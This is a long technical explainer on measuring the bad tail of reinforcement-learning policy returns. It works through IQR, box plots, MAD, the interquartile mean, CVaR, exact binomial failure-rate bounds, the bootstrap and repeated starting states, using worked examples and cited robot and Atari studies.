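*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) measured how much return a cautious policy gives up. In the simulation, a spacecraft has 25 days to inspect satellites and can usually reach only some of them. An ordinary inspection earns between 1 and 4 points. A high-risk one earns 2.5 points more if it succeeds, but has a 15% chance of failing and losing 8 points. For a target worth 2.5 points, taking the risk raises the expected reward from 2.5 to 3.05.

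The policy predicts the distribution of returns for each possible target and picks the one with the highest value of

mean − λ · variance

where a larger λ means more caution. Abdin trained three policies at each setting and tested all of them on the same 4,000 missions. He counts a mission as a loss if its total return is below zero. The spacecraft survives, and such losses are common, so the study concerns an ordinary bad tail and not a 1-in-2,000 catastrophe.

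| Policy | Mean return | 10% quantile | Mission losses | Targets inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (risk-neutral) | 8.96 | −1.21 | 12.9% | 2.99 |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 0.02 | 10.0% | 2.77 |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 2.42 | 7.5% | 2.52 |
| Random choice of target | 7.01 | −1.99 | 13.1% | 2.47 |

The most cautious setting cut mission losses from 12.9% to 7.5% but lowered the mean return by about a quarter. The worst return in 12,000 test runs improved from −22.6 to −14.8. But the policies with λ = 0.3 earned slightly less on average than choosing targets at random.

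Lower variance didn't always mean fewer losses. Abdin also calculated the plans with the highest mean at each level of variance. One had about a third less variance than the risk-neutral policy but more losses (14.2% of missions, compared with 12.9%). Its variance included differences between easy and hard missions, while the learned policies mainly avoided uncertainty within each mission.

Whether the cautious setting (λ = 0.3) is worthwhile depends on how much harm a losing mission does outside the simulation. Over 1,000 missions, this setting prevents about 54 losing missions but earns 2,300 fewer points than the risk-neutral policy, or about 43 points for each one prevented. The returns already include the points lost in failed inspections, so λ = 0.3 is better only if preventing a losing mission has additional value to the operator equal to nearly five average missions.

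## What do the interquartile range and outliers show, and what do they hide?

The interquartile range (IQR) shows how much a policy's returns vary in the middle half of its episodes, but not how bad the worst quarter are. A box plot marks outliers individually, so it can reveal a catastrophe that the IQR misses. But the usual rule picks outliers by how unusual a return is for that policy, not by how much harm it represents.

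Suppose a tester runs two policies for 20 episodes each and sorts the returns:

- Policy A returns −200, 96, 97, 98, 98, 99, 99, 100, 100, 100, 101, 101, 101, 102, 102, 103, 103, 104, 104 and 105.
- Policy B returns each whole number from 76 to 95 once.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85.65 | 85.5 |
| Median | 100.5 | 85.5 |
| IQR | 4 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 67.3 | 5.9 |
| Lowest return | −200 | 76 |

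A has the higher mean, the higher median and the smaller IQR, but it fails badly in one episode out of 20. The standard deviation and the average of the worst 10% of episodes do reflect this failure. That average is −52 for A and 76.5 for B.

### Quartiles and box plots

The quartiles divide the sorted returns into four equal groups. With 20 returns, the simplest method is to split the list into a lower ten and an upper ten and take the median of each. The middle values of A's lower ten are 98 and 99, so the first quartile, Q₁, is 98.5. The third quartile, Q₃, is 102.5, and

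IQR = Q₃ − Q₁ = 4

For B, the quartiles are 80.5 and 90.5, so the IQR is 10.

Other methods give slightly different IQRs. SAS (2021), a maker of statistical software, notes that its default rule differs from the one shared by R, Julia and the Python packages NumPy and SciPy. The R rule gives IQRs of 3.5 for A and 9.5 for B, while the SAS default gives 4 and 10. The rule in NIST's *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives 4.5 and 10.5.

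Hyndman and Fan (1996), in *Sample Quantiles in Statistical Packages*, called for a single standard for computing quantiles. Langford (2006), in *Quartiles in Elementary Statistics*, still found at least a dozen methods for computing quartiles in textbooks, calculators and software. The choice of method hardly matters for A and B, but it can matter a lot when a quartile falls in a gap between good and bad episodes.

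The statistician John Tukey introduced the *box plot* in the 1970s to summarize such data. The box runs from Q₁ to Q₃, with a line at the median. Lin, Zhang and Tong (2025), in *When Tukey meets Chauvenet*, explain how two limits called *fences* determine the rest of the plot:

lower fence = Q₁ − 1.5 · IQR

upper fence = Q₃ + 1.5 · IQR

A line called a whisker runs from each end of the box to the farthest return inside the fence. Any return beyond a fence appears as a separate point, and most people now call such points outliers.

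A's fences are at 92.5 and 108.5. Its whiskers reach 96 and 105, and the return of −200 appears as a point far below them. B's fences are at 65.5 and 105.5, and all its returns lie between them, so it has no outliers. In this case the box plot shows A's very low return, unless someone hides the outlying points to make the plot tidier.

Whether a return counts as an outlier depends on the policy's other returns. A return of 90 would be an outlier for A, although only five of B's episodes did better. Tukey also drew outer fences at three IQRs from the quartiles. A's lower one is at 86.5, so a return of 85 would be an extreme outlier for A but ordinary for B. According to *Unifying Boxplots* (Gang, Lin and Tong), Tukey only called such points "outside" or "far out", and people began using the fences as a definitive test for outliers later.

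### Why 0.7% of ordinary returns are outliers

Some returns fall outside the fences even when nothing has gone wrong. In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the quartiles lie 0.6745 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The IQR is therefore 1.349 standard deviations, and each fence lies

0.6745 + 1.5 · 1.349 ≈ 2.70

standard deviations from the mean. About 0.35% of values lie beyond that distance on each side, or 0.7% in total. The share is higher in small samples, where the quartiles themselves are rough estimates.

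The number of these false alarms grows with the number of test episodes. A policy with normally distributed returns would produce about 7 outliers in 1,000 episodes and 70 in 10,000, and about half of them would be unusually good returns. *Letter-value plots* (Hofmann, Kafadar and Wickham, 2011) gives an example with 135,605 internet sessions, where box plots marked far too many points to investigate individually.

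Lin and colleagues move the fences outward as the sample grows. They replace the multiplier 1.5 with one chosen so that normal data produce an average of half a false alarm per sample, for samples of any size. The approximate formula in *Unifying Boxplots* gives a multiplier of about 1.2 for 20 episodes and 2.5 for 10,000. *ChauBoxplot and AdaptiveBoxplot* (2026) describes free software for this plot and some alternatives.

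Different outlier rules can mark different points in the same data. Gang and colleagues apply several rules to the numbers 9, 16, 18, 20, 20, 22, 22, 24, 26, 36 and 50. Tukey's fences and the rule from Lin and colleagues both mark 9, 36 and 50. A rule that limits the expected share of false alarms among the marked points marks only 36 and 50. A stricter rule, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, marks only 50.

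These corrections make sense for avoiding false alarms but are less suitable for a safety test, because a mild failure that counts as an outlier after 20 episodes may not count as one after 10,000. A threshold taken from the task, such as "the robot fell" or "the return was below zero", doesn't change when the tester collects more data.

Hofmann and colleagues instead add more detail to the plot. Their letter-value plot starts with the quartiles and continues outward to the lowest and highest eighth, sixteenth and so on, as far as the data allow reliable estimates. Suppose a tester ran 10,000 episodes of a policy with the same proportions of returns as A. The 6.25% quantile would be 96 and the 3.125% quantile would be −200, so the plot would show that the drop is between those two quantiles. Twenty episodes are too few to locate the drop this way.

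### How nearly a quarter of episodes can fail unnoticed

A's first quartile depends only on its fifth- and sixth-lowest returns. The four lowest could be any numbers below those two without affecting it. Suppose returns of −200 replace A's lowest returns one at a time:

| Episodes that return −200 | Mean | Median | IQR | Lower fence | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 85.65 | 100.5 | 4 | 92.5 | 1 |
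| 4 of 20 | 41.1 | 100.5 | 4 | 92.5 | 4 |
| 5 of 20 | 26.2 | 100.5 | 153 | −280 | 0 |
| 6 of 20 | 11.25 | 100.5 | 302.5 | −653.75 | 0 |

A policy that fails in a fifth of its episodes has the same median and IQR as one that fails in a twentieth. Their box plots are also nearly identical, because the four returns of −200 overlap and look like a single point.

A fifth failure widens the IQR sharply, which pushes the lower fence below −200, so the plot no longer shows any outliers. A plot without outliers can therefore belong to a policy that never fails or to one that fails more than a quarter of the time.

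With exactly five failures, the result also depends on which quartile method the software uses. The first quartile falls between −200 and 99, and the IQR is 78 by the R rule, 153 by the simple method and 228 by NIST's. All five failures still count as outliers under the R rule, but none do under the other two.

Statisticians describe this tolerance by a *breakdown value*, the smallest share of the data that, if changed, can move a statistic arbitrarily far. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give a breakdown value of 25% for the IQR and 0% for the standard deviation in large samples. In a test of 1,000 episodes, 249 could therefore be arbitrarily bad without moving the IQR. A high breakdown value is useful when measurements contain occasional recording errors, but it also keeps real failures from affecting the statistic.

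In practice the IQR may change a little, because failures also replace some returns that would not have been among the lowest. Suppose a fifth of episodes fail at random and the rest have normally distributed returns. The first quartile of all the returns then falls near the low end of the successful ones, and the IQR is about 2.0 of their standard deviations instead of 1.35. But this wider IQR looks like slightly uneven performance, and it is the same whether a failure lowers the return by 50 points or 50,000.

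The standard deviation has the opposite weakness. A's one failure raises it from 2.5 to 67.3, which helps reveal the failure but describes the other 19 episodes poorly. The standard deviation is also a poor basis for finding outliers. A common rule marks any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. If three of A's episodes return −200, they lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation so much that each lies only 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, and the rule misses all three. Rousseeuw and Hubert call this *masking*.

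### Median absolute deviation and the lower confidence bound

The *median absolute deviation*, or MAD, is the median distance from the median, which appeared earlier as the measure of spread that Flageat and colleagues use. It is even less sensitive to failures than the IQR. In symbols,

MAD = median of |Gᵢ − median(G)|

Half of A's returns lie within about 2 points of its median, so its MAD is 2. B's MAD is 5. Some statisticians multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation for normal data, but Flageat and colleagues don't.

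The MAD has a breakdown value of 50%. If nine of A's 20 episodes returned −200, its MAD would rise only to 4, still below B's, and its median would remain 100.5, but its mean would be −33.7.

Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because testers often run few episodes, and one odd result can greatly change the standard deviation. They mention the IQR as an alternative that better indicates the worst returns. They then use the MAD as the spread in the score from the previous section, mean − α · spread. They call this score the *lower confidence bound*, a name from Bayesian optimization, a method of searching for good settings with few trials. Despite the name, it doesn't guarantee that returns stay above the bound with any particular probability. At α = 1, the ranking of A and B depends on the measure of spread:

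| Measure of spread | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 83.65 | 80.5 | A |
| IQR | 81.65 | 75.5 | A |
| Standard deviation | 18.4 | 79.6 | B |

With the MAD, A ranks above B at every α, so raising α out of caution only increases the lead of the policy that fails. With the standard deviation, B ranks above A at any α above about 0.0025.

Flageat and colleagues also suggest replacing the mean with the median when there are few episodes. The mean is the only part of the score that a rare failure can affect. With the median, the version of A that fails nine times in 20 would score 96.5, and B would score 80.5.

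Their robot experiments also compared SAC and TD3 with two evolutionary methods. Evolution strategies (ES) tests many slightly altered copies of a policy and moves its parameters toward the better ones. R-ES is a version of ES that also optimizes for a low standard deviation over 32 repeated runs. The table gives results for the four-legged Ant with random starts, averaged over the middle half of ten training runs. The standard deviations are approximate, calculated from scores that Flageat and colleagues report at α = 2.

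| Algorithm | Mean return | MAD | Score with MAD, α = 2,000 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 3,646 | about 770 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 2,394 | about 800 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 4,627 | about 50 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 4,865 | about 20 |

SAC has the highest mean, but at α = 2,000 both evolutionary methods overtake it. Flageat and colleagues conclude that average performance trades off against consistency.

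The last column suggests a more serious problem. SAC's standard deviation is about 450 times its MAD, compared with about 1.5 times for normal data, and its median return is about 170 points above its mean. Evidently, most episodes return almost the same amount, while a minority do far worse. Losing about 3,700 points in one episode out of 22 would fit these figures, but so would other patterns, because the figures combine several policies.

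The MAD makes this variation look negligible. According to the table, SAC would lose its lead only if a user valued one point of MAD at more than 1,300 points of mean return. With the standard deviation, an α of about 2.7 would be enough. Flageat and colleagues find similar trends with all three measures of spread, "but at a different scale", and the bad episodes show up in that difference in scale.

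They also describe the evolutionary methods as more consistent under every kind of noise. That is true for Ant but not for HalfCheetah, where ES had a MAD of 154 with random starts, compared with 151 for SAC and 100 for TD3. Consistency is also not always worth having. When Ant's policy parameters were noisy, R-ES had a MAD of 0.00 but an average return of 6.

The choice of measure also affects training. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) tested nine measures of spread as penalties. Those based on variance made training unstable, while the Gini deviation and the CVaR deviation more consistently gave high returns and cautious policies. The Gini deviation depends on the typical difference between two randomly chosen returns, and the CVaR deviation compares the mean return with the average return of the worst episodes.

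### The interquartile mean

The *interquartile mean* (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the data and averages the rest. The IQM is 100.5 for A and 85.5 for B, which makes A look 15 points better even though their ordinary means are almost equal.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) for comparing training algorithms. Each data point is a training run's average score over many episodes of one game, rescaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average person. Ten runs on each of 26 Atari games give 260 scores, and the IQM averages the middle 130.

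For this purpose, the IQM has clear advantages over the mean and the median. A few games can dominate the mean. For example, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond, which raised their averages across all 55 games. The median could stay the same even if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half the games, whereas the IQM would fall sharply.

The IQM also needs fewer training runs, which are expensive. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see how much the results varied. With the median, they needed about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. They needed far fewer with the IQM. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports the IQM because it is less sensitive than the mean to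 an unusual training run.

A researcher comparing which algorithm usually works better can reasonably ignore one lucky or unlucky run. But a safety tester needs to know how often a particular policy fails and how badly, and those failures are in the lowest quarter of scores, which the IQM drops. The HackAtari tests apply the IQM to single episodes, which removes failures directly. Agarwal and colleagues apply it to each run's average score, so averaging obscures a rare failure before the IQM drops the worst runs.

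Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the share of scores above every possible threshold in addition to reporting the IQM, because the plot keeps all the data. Another of their measures, the *optimality gap*, is the average shortfall below a target. Applied to single episodes with a target of 80, it is 14 for A and 0.5 for B. Returns above the target count as zero shortfall, so they can't compensate for a failure.

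Other researchers report measures of both the middle and the tail. For repeated runs of a fixed policy, Chan and colleagues measure spread with the IQR and risk with the average return of the worst episodes. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the two measures as complementary, since the IQR excludes the tails.

### Two clusters and wide spreads in Atari

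Even a complete box plot can mislead if the returns form two clusters. If ten episodes return 20 and ten return 100, the box stretches from 20 to 100 with the median line at 60, although no episode returned 60. The plot has no outliers and doesn't show that the middle is empty, but a histogram would show the gap.

The scores of Clary and colleagues' Q\*bert policies are a real example, with two peaks. Policies trained with two other algorithms didn't produce two peaks, so the game alone probably doesn't cause them.

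In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when Clary and colleagues combined the scores of ten separately trained policies, so it may be enough to pick a policy from a better training run. For Q\*bert, by contrast, a tester should find out what separates good episodes from bad ones.

Scores had a different distribution in Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. They covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, a pattern that Clary and colleagues call fat-tailed. The usual summary, a mean of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, would not show this spread, because the standard error measures uncertainty about the mean. If the standard error comes from all 1,000 games by the ten policies, the standard deviation of the scores is about 100.

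Outlier rules can miss very low scores when the spread is this wide. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 400, the quartiles would be 100 and 300, and the lower fence, below which a score counts as an outlier, would be −200. Even a score of zero, the worst possible result, would not be flagged.

A distribution can also have a narrow centre and long tails. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal distribution, and one in 16 of its values lies outside the fences, about nine times the share for normal data. All of these values come from the same distribution. Many outliers may therefore mean many separate problems or just a long-tailed distribution, and the plot alone doesn't show which.

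Clary and colleagues also warn against choosing a policy by its highest score, because this favours variable policies over good ones. Policy A would be chosen by this rule too, with a highest score of 105 against 95. They recommend publishing the whole distribution. Collecting it only requires running the finished policy, which takes far less computing than training another one.

### Skewed returns, score ceilings and an IQR of zero

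Tukey's fences lie equally far from the two ends of the box. This suits symmetric data, but returns are often lopsided because there is a maximum score. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, an episode can earn at most 1,000 points, so a good policy's returns cluster just below 1,000, with a tail of lower returns.

Suppose a policy loses an average of 20 points from a maximum return of 1,000, with small losses common and larger ones steadily rarer (an exponential distribution). The quartiles of its returns are about 972 and 994, and the fences are at 939 and 1,027. No return can exceed the upper fence, but 4.8% fall below the lower one. A test of 1,000 episodes would therefore produce about 48 outliers, and in nearly all of them the policy would have done only slightly worse than usual. If the robot fell and earned only 50 points, that return would stand apart on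 the plot, but it would add one to the count of outliers, just as a return of 935 would.

Rousseeuw and Hubert describe a box plot that adjusts its fences for skew. This reduces the number of returns wrongly flagged as outliers, but whether a return is flagged still depends only on how it compares with the others.

With a stronger policy, the box can shrink to a line. If 16 of 20 episodes earn the full 1,000 points, both quartiles are 1,000 and the IQR is zero. The fences are then also at 1,000, so every other return is an outlier, whether it is 999 or 0. The same happens when an episode earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the policy succeeds more than three quarters of the time.

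When the IQR is zero, more than half the returns equal the median, so the MAD is zero too. Gang and colleagues recommend using the MAD in this case, mistakenly claiming that it is zero only if all the values are identical. A tester whose IQR is zero should instead list the returns below the ceiling and count how many are failures.

### What to do with an outlier

Deleting A's return of −200 as a fluke would raise A's mean to 100.7 and lower its standard deviation to 2.5, making A look both better and steadier than B. NIST advises first investigating why an outlier appeared and whether similar values are likely to appear again. For a trained policy whose parameters no longer change, they often are.

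A tester can investigate only if they have saved enough to recreate the episode: the exact starting state, the policy's parameters, the simulator's version and settings, and the random seed. The tester first replays the episode with everything unchanged. If the return is −200 again, they can watch the episode step by step to find where it went wrong. If it isn't, something outside the saved record affected the result, such as a timing difference or a logging fault.

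Next, the tester should replay the same start many times with fresh random numbers. If the policy fails every time, the start is the likely trigger, and nearby starts may be dangerous too. If it fails in two of 50 replays, chance during the episode matters more. Running another policy from that start can show whether the failure was avoidable.

Rousseeuw and Hubert point out that an outlier may be an error, the result of exceptional circumstances, or a member of a different population. For a policy, these might correspond to a simulator fault, an unlucky sequence of events, and a type of starting state that the policy never learned to handle. Only a simulator fault justifies correcting the data. The tester should then fix the fault and rerun every episode it could have affected, including the ones that went well, because rerunning only the failures would bias the results in the policy's favor.

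In all other cases the −200 stays in the data. The tester should not add the 50 replays to the original set of 20. The tester chose their start because the policy had failed there, so including them would greatly exaggerate how often the policy fails across the full range of starts.

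## How is the bad tail measured, and how many episodes does that take?

Testers usually measure the bad tail by a low quantile of the return, the average return of the worst episodes (CVaR), the failure probability or the lowest return observed. All four depend on a few bad episodes, so estimating them accurately takes far more episodes than estimating a mean. For example, a tester needs 299 episodes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a policy fails less than 1% of the time.

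The table shows the four measures for the twenty returns of policies A and B from the previous section. Any return below zero counts as a failure.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 96 | 77 |
| Average of worst 10% (CVaR) | −52 | 76.5 |
| Failures | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Lowest return | −200 | 76 |

### Low quantiles

To estimate the α quantile from N episodes, the tester sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes the one in position αN, rounded up. With 20 episodes and α = 10%, that is the second-lowest return. By this measure A looks better than B, because A's one failure lies below the quantile and, as with the IQR, its size makes no difference. At α = 5%, A's quantile is the return from that failure, −200, so how A is judged depends on the tester's choice of α.

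In finance, a high quantile of losses is called *value at risk*. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) points out another weakness, which is that the value at risk of two investments held together can exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. The same can happen with a robot that loses 100 points in 4% of its jobs and nothing in the others. The 95% quantile of its loss per job is zero. Over two independent jobs, the chance of at least one loss is 7.8%, so the 95% quantile of the total loss is 100.

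### The average of the worst episodes

CVaR averages all the quantiles below α. If q(u) is the u quantile of the return,

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) · ∫₀^α q(u) du

In a sample, CVaR is the mean of the αN lowest returns. It is (−200 + 96)/2 = −52 for A and (76 + 77)/2 = 76.5 for B, so CVaR ranks B above A, whereas the 10% quantile ranked A above B.

When αN isn't a whole number, one episode gets partial weight. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes this as taking only the required fraction of probability at the cutoff. The worst 10% of 25 episodes is 2.5 episodes, so the third-lowest return gets half weight. The same rule gave −17.7 for the thirteen-square board, where the start that returns −20 makes up 7.7 of the ten percentage points and the start that returns −10 makes up the other 2.3.

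Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a way to calculate CVaR without finding the quantile first. Rewritten for returns, it is

CVaR_α(G) = highest value, over all numbers c, of c − (1/α) · E[max(c − G, 0)]

With c = 96 for A, only the return of −200 falls short, by 296 points, or an average of 14.8 over the 20 episodes. Dividing by 0.1 gives 148, and 96 − 148 = −52. No other c gives a higher result. Their formula is for losses, and they label the worst 10% as 0.9, whereas Tetteh and Fleming label it 0.1, so it helps to check which convention a study uses.

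This formula also shows that CVaR estimates from small samples are too high on average, because the calculation picks the c that gives the highest value for the sampled returns rather than for the full distribution. For example, if a policy returns −200 in 5% of episodes and 100 in the rest, its true CVaR for the worst 10% is −50. A test of 20 episodes gives the following estimates.

| Failures in 20 episodes | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
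|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 100 |
| One | 38% | −50 |
| Two or more | 26% | −200 |

The estimates average −36. This bias is a smaller problem than the one in the first row, which shows that more than a third of these tests would find no bad tail at all.

CVaR can also be hard to interpret. A's CVaR of −52 is the average of one disaster and one ordinary episode, and none of its episodes returned anything close to that. Two episodes of −52 each would give the same figure. If a task has a distinct kind of failure, such as a fall, reporting how often it happened and how bad it was as two separate numbers is clearer.

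### Failure rates and the lowest return

The failure probability p is the chance that an episode ends in a defined failure, estimated as the number of failures divided by the number of episodes. This estimate ignores how bad each failure was. It also depends on the threshold for failure, which the tester should set before the test. Otherwise, the tester could set it just below the worst observed return and report no failures.

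The lowest observed return needs no definition or cutoff, but it depends on the number of episodes in the test. If a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes on average, the chance that the lowest return comes from a failure is 2% in a test of 20 episodes and 63% in a test of 1,000. Comparing the lowest returns of two policies is therefore unfair unless both ran for the same number of episodes.

If the episodes are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the chance that episode N + 1 turns out worse than all N before it is at most 1/(N + 1). After 20 episodes, that bound is 4.8%. It doesn't limit how much worse the new episode might be.

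### What one failure in 20 episodes can prove

If episodes are independent and each fails with probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval for p, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves out only values that make the observed count very unlikely. For A's one failure in 20, the lower limit is the p at which one or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%:

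1 − (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.13%

The upper limit is the p at which one failure or none would have a probability of 2.5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 25%

A may therefore fail once in 800 episodes or once in four.

The textbook formula, based on the normal distribution, gives 5% plus or minus 9.6 percentage points, which includes negative failure rates. NIST's *Confidence intervals* calls any method that can produce impossible limits inferior. For small samples or few failures it gives the exact method, whose 90% interval for four defective items out of 20 runs from about 7% to 40%. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013), exact intervals are wider than approximate ones but reach at least the stated confidence for every possible failure rate, rather than only on average. That guarantee seems worth the extra width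 for a safety test.

B had no failures, so only the upper limit matters. With 95% confidence,

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 20, the upper limit is 14%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication approximate the upper limit as 3/N.

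B could therefore fail more often than A. If the two policies were equally safe and there was one failure in their 40 episodes, it would be A's half the time. Twenty returns from each policy show that A can fail badly, but they are almost no evidence that B can't.

### Planning the number of episodes

The same calculation gives the length of a test in advance. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs:

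| Failures in the test | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A tester needs 5,990 episodes without a catastrophe to rule out the earlier example's rate of one in 2,000. The 500-episode test in that example could only have shown that the rate was below 0.6%, which is twelve times the true rate.

A policy can be good enough and still not pass. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 clean episodes is only 22%. The longer test that allows three failures raises the chance to about 46%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the policy would pass the short test 74% of the time. (The next section covers methods that find or forecast rare failures with fewer episodes.)

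These limits hold only if the tester fixes the plan beforehand. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) advises writing down the number of episodes and the rule for drawing starts before the first run, and warns in particular against testing until enough good results come in. Suppose a tester runs batches of 299 episodes and starts again after every batch with a failure. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing each batch, so it has about a 50% chance of passing at least one of the first 14.

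Vincent and colleagues checked such limits on simulated robot arms whose policies had learned from demonstrations. For each of five tasks, they ran 1,000 episodes to establish the true performance, then calculated 100 limits from 40 episodes each. The limits, which should hold 95% of the time, held in 90% to 97% of cases. Success rates taken directly from the 40 episodes were too high about half the time, as expected of unbiased estimates, so they are a poor basis for a safety claim. A real robot poured ice successfully in 38 of 50 attempts, or 76%, and the 95% lower limit on its success rate was 64%.

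### Limits for quantiles and CVaR

A similar calculation gives limits for a quantile, because the number of returns at or below it also follows a binomial distribution. With 20 episodes, we can be 96% confident that the 10% quantile is no higher than the fifth-lowest return, which is 98 for A and 80 for B. A lower limit is harder to get, because there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 episodes falls in the worst 10%. Even the lowest return is therefore a valid lower limit only 88% of the time. A lower limit with 95% confidence requires 29 episodes for the 10% quantile and 299 for the 1% quantile.

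Estimating CVaR takes more information than estimating a quantile, because CVaR depends on how far the tail extends. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives error bounds for quantiles without restricting the tail, but its bounds for CVaR assume that extreme outcomes become rare quickly. If the task has a worst possible return, the tester can use that instead of this assumption.

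One method starts from a limit on the whole distribution. Vincent and colleagues give a formula, which they then improve slightly, for the share of bad episodes that a test may have missed. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probability of a return at or below any given value exceeds the observed share by no more than

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) turns this into a limit for CVaR. For returns, the limit is

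(1 − ε/α) · (average of the worst α − ε of observed returns) + (ε/α) · (worst possible return)

In effect, the calculation assigns the worst possible return to a share ε of all episodes. If ε is at least α, the limit equals the worst possible return, regardless of the observed returns. For the worst 10% at 95% confidence, this happens in any test with fewer than 150 episodes. With 1,000 episodes, the worst possible return still gets 39% of the weight, and with 10,000 it gets 12%.

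*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) uses a simpler error margin, (range/α) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), where the range is the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. With this margin, estimating the worst-10% average to within a tenth of the range takes about 18,400 episodes. Such formulas hold for every distribution within the range, so the typical error is much smaller. But a tester who relies on a smaller error has to assume something about the part of the tail the test didn't reach.

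### Why resampling can't reveal unseen failures

The *bootstrap* is a popular way to get error bars without a formula. The computer draws a new sample of 20 from the 20 observed returns, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the statistic. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the results estimates the statistic's uncertainty.

For A, 36% of the resamples leave out the −200 return and give a CVaR of about 97. Another 38% contain it once and give about −52, and the rest contain it at least twice and give −200. The middle 95% of these CVaR estimates runs from −200 to 98. This range is rough, but it shows that the estimate of −52 is almost useless on its own.

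The bootstrap makes B look safer than the data justify. Every resample contains only values between 76 and 95, so the CVaR never drops below 76. But under the exact method, B's failure rate could be as high as 14%.

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that extra resamples reduce only the noise from resampling and cannot make up for a small sample. It describes the ordinary bootstrap as unreliable for quantiles in small samples and useless for the sample maximum. The lowest return has the same problem, because 64% of resamples of 20 different returns have the same minimum as the original sample.

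### Twenty starts, five times each

All these methods treat episodes as independent draws from the initial-state distribution. Suppose a tester draws 20 starts and runs five episodes from each. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, the five episodes from a start are identical, so the tester has only 20 independent results. When none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 14%. Treating all 100 episodes as independent would give 3%.

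With some chance during the episode, the answer lies in between. If V is the part of the variance that comes from differences between starts, and W the part that comes from chance during episodes, the variance of the overall average is

V/20 + W/100 for 20 starts with five episodes each

(V + W)/100 for 100 starts with one episode each

If V and W are equal, the 100 repeated episodes give about as much information as 33 independent ones. For a fixed number of episodes, using new starts estimates the mean return and the overall failure rate at least as precisely as repeating starts.

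The same problem arises in tests of language models, where several questions may concern the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that treating the questions in one reading test as independent made the standard error about three times too small. Miller recommends a *clustered* standard error, which accounts for how closely scores within a group agree. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how AI models read bar charts, uses a bootstrap that resamples whole charts, keeping all the questions about each chart together. A tester can resample whole starts in the same way, but the resamples will still lack any ruinous start that the test never included.

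Miller also suggests averaging the repeated answers to each question before calculating the standard error of the mean. This works for a mean but can hide the bad tail. If five episodes from one start return 100 four times and −200 once, their average is 40, which doesn't show the failure. For tail measures, the tester should keep the individual returns.

Large published tests can use few starting states. In the Overcooked study, Wang and Liu played 4,000 games per policy from only 40 randomly edited kitchens. Even if none of those 40 had ruined a policy's score, up to 7% of all random edits might still do so.

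### Safe on average, unsafe in the tail

Tetteh and Fleming used the worst-10% average to test algorithms meant to keep a robot safe. Their tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulations where unsafe behaviour adds to a cost. In the navigation tasks, a robot does things like reach goals or press buttons among hazards, and each step can add one point of cost for every type of violation. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25 points of cost per episode.

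They started with five standard algorithms: CPO, FOCOPS and "Lagrangian" versions of SAC, TRPO and PPO. All five try to maximize reward while keeping the average cost within the budget. The Lagrangian versions do this by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the objective and raising the multiple while the average is over budget. Two policies with the same average cost get the same correction, even if one spreads its cost evenly across episodes and the other concentrates it in a few.

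Tetteh and Fleming ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, without random action choices, and averaged the ten highest costs. They call a policy *tail-safe* if this average is at most 25. Each row below averages the results of one to four training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-10% cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
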